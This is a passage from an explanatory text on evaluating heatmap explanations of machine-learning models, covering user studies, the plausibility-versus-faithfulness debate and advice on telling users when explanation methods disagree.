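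Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether people can use heatmaps to spot a defective model. Their 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the five models:

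| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained to rely on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions. Most participants noticed that the heatmap for the model that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended that model. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal model's.

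### Should plausibility count in an evaluation?

The case against comparing explanations with what users expect is that an explanation should help someone understand a decision, right or wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that users do not want to be persuaded, so a system built to persuade them works against them. It calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

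One reason to assess plausibility is that it can affect how closely people examine an explanation. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people look for an account that is good enough and seldom go on to seek the accurate one. A radiologist who sees a sensible heatmap may not examine it closely enough to notice that the model relies on a spurious clue, and designers who ignore plausibility cannot anticipate this. Faithfulness alone may not be enough either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a task in which no heatmap helped people, although the heatmaps were about as faithful there as in tasks where they did help. The paper suggests that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for.

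Some authors take a position in between. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) says that researchers should not avoid measuring plausibility but should never use it as the only measure. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which concerns explanations that language models write about themselves, says that the choice of which of the two properties to put first should depend on the application.

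Judging the explanation and the model separately resolves much of this dispute. Plausibility is a poor way to choose between explanation methods, because the most plausible map may hide a fault. In the choice study, one participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone choosing by intuition might have discarded that explanation and missed the warning. But once a map has passed tests of faithfulness, an implausible result is useful evidence about the model, as with the dogs and their backgrounds. High fidelity still does not show that a model relies on the intended evidence, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes.

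Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts in procurement fraud to judge explanations of 45 invoices. The experts accepted 90.3% of the new method's supporting features, 88.2% of LRP's and 86.6% of LIME's. The new method's lead over LRP amounts to about one invoice. The experts judged whether the reasons suited the invoice, which they could do without knowing how the network worked, so their approval does not show that the explanations describe the network accurately.

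### What to tell users when methods disagree

Showing people every explanation and letting them compare does not ensure that they interpret the explanations correctly. Xuan and colleagues gave their nine participants a dashboard with three kinds of explanation, which together answered every question in the interview. Participants tended to choose one favourite and use it for every question. When another explanation seemed to agree with it, they took this as confirmation, and when another conflicted with it, some ignored the conflicting one. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct earlier misreadings either.

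Stating the limits of an explanation worked better. Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot that first tells users why an explanation cannot answer their question, then gives them one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

If two methods disagree because they answer different questions, users need the answers more than the methods' names. For the unanimous vote, a good summary would be "Compared with three no votes, each yes vote contributed equally. Changing any single vote would not have changed the result." For the handwritten digit, it would be "The network classifies this as a 4 because the top is open. A stroke across the gap would make it a 9." Both summaries also describe the effect of a change, which many people will otherwise try to work out from the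 colours.

Any heatmap shown alongside such a summary should have a caption that says what a score of zero means and which baseline the method used. Developers choosing the method could consult a fuller record, such as the one *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, 2022) proposes. It documents how a method calculates its scores, how those scores respond to changes in the model and data, and how people perceive the result. Boggust found that users often pick a method because it is popular.

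If a disagreement remains after the five steps for tracing its cause, developers should tell users that the explanation is unsettled and which features are in doubt. Averaging the maps or showing only the most sensible-looking one would hide this. Developers also shouldn't present agreement as proof of accuracy, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. For important decisions, the developer can change the disputed feature, rerun the model, and tell the user the result.
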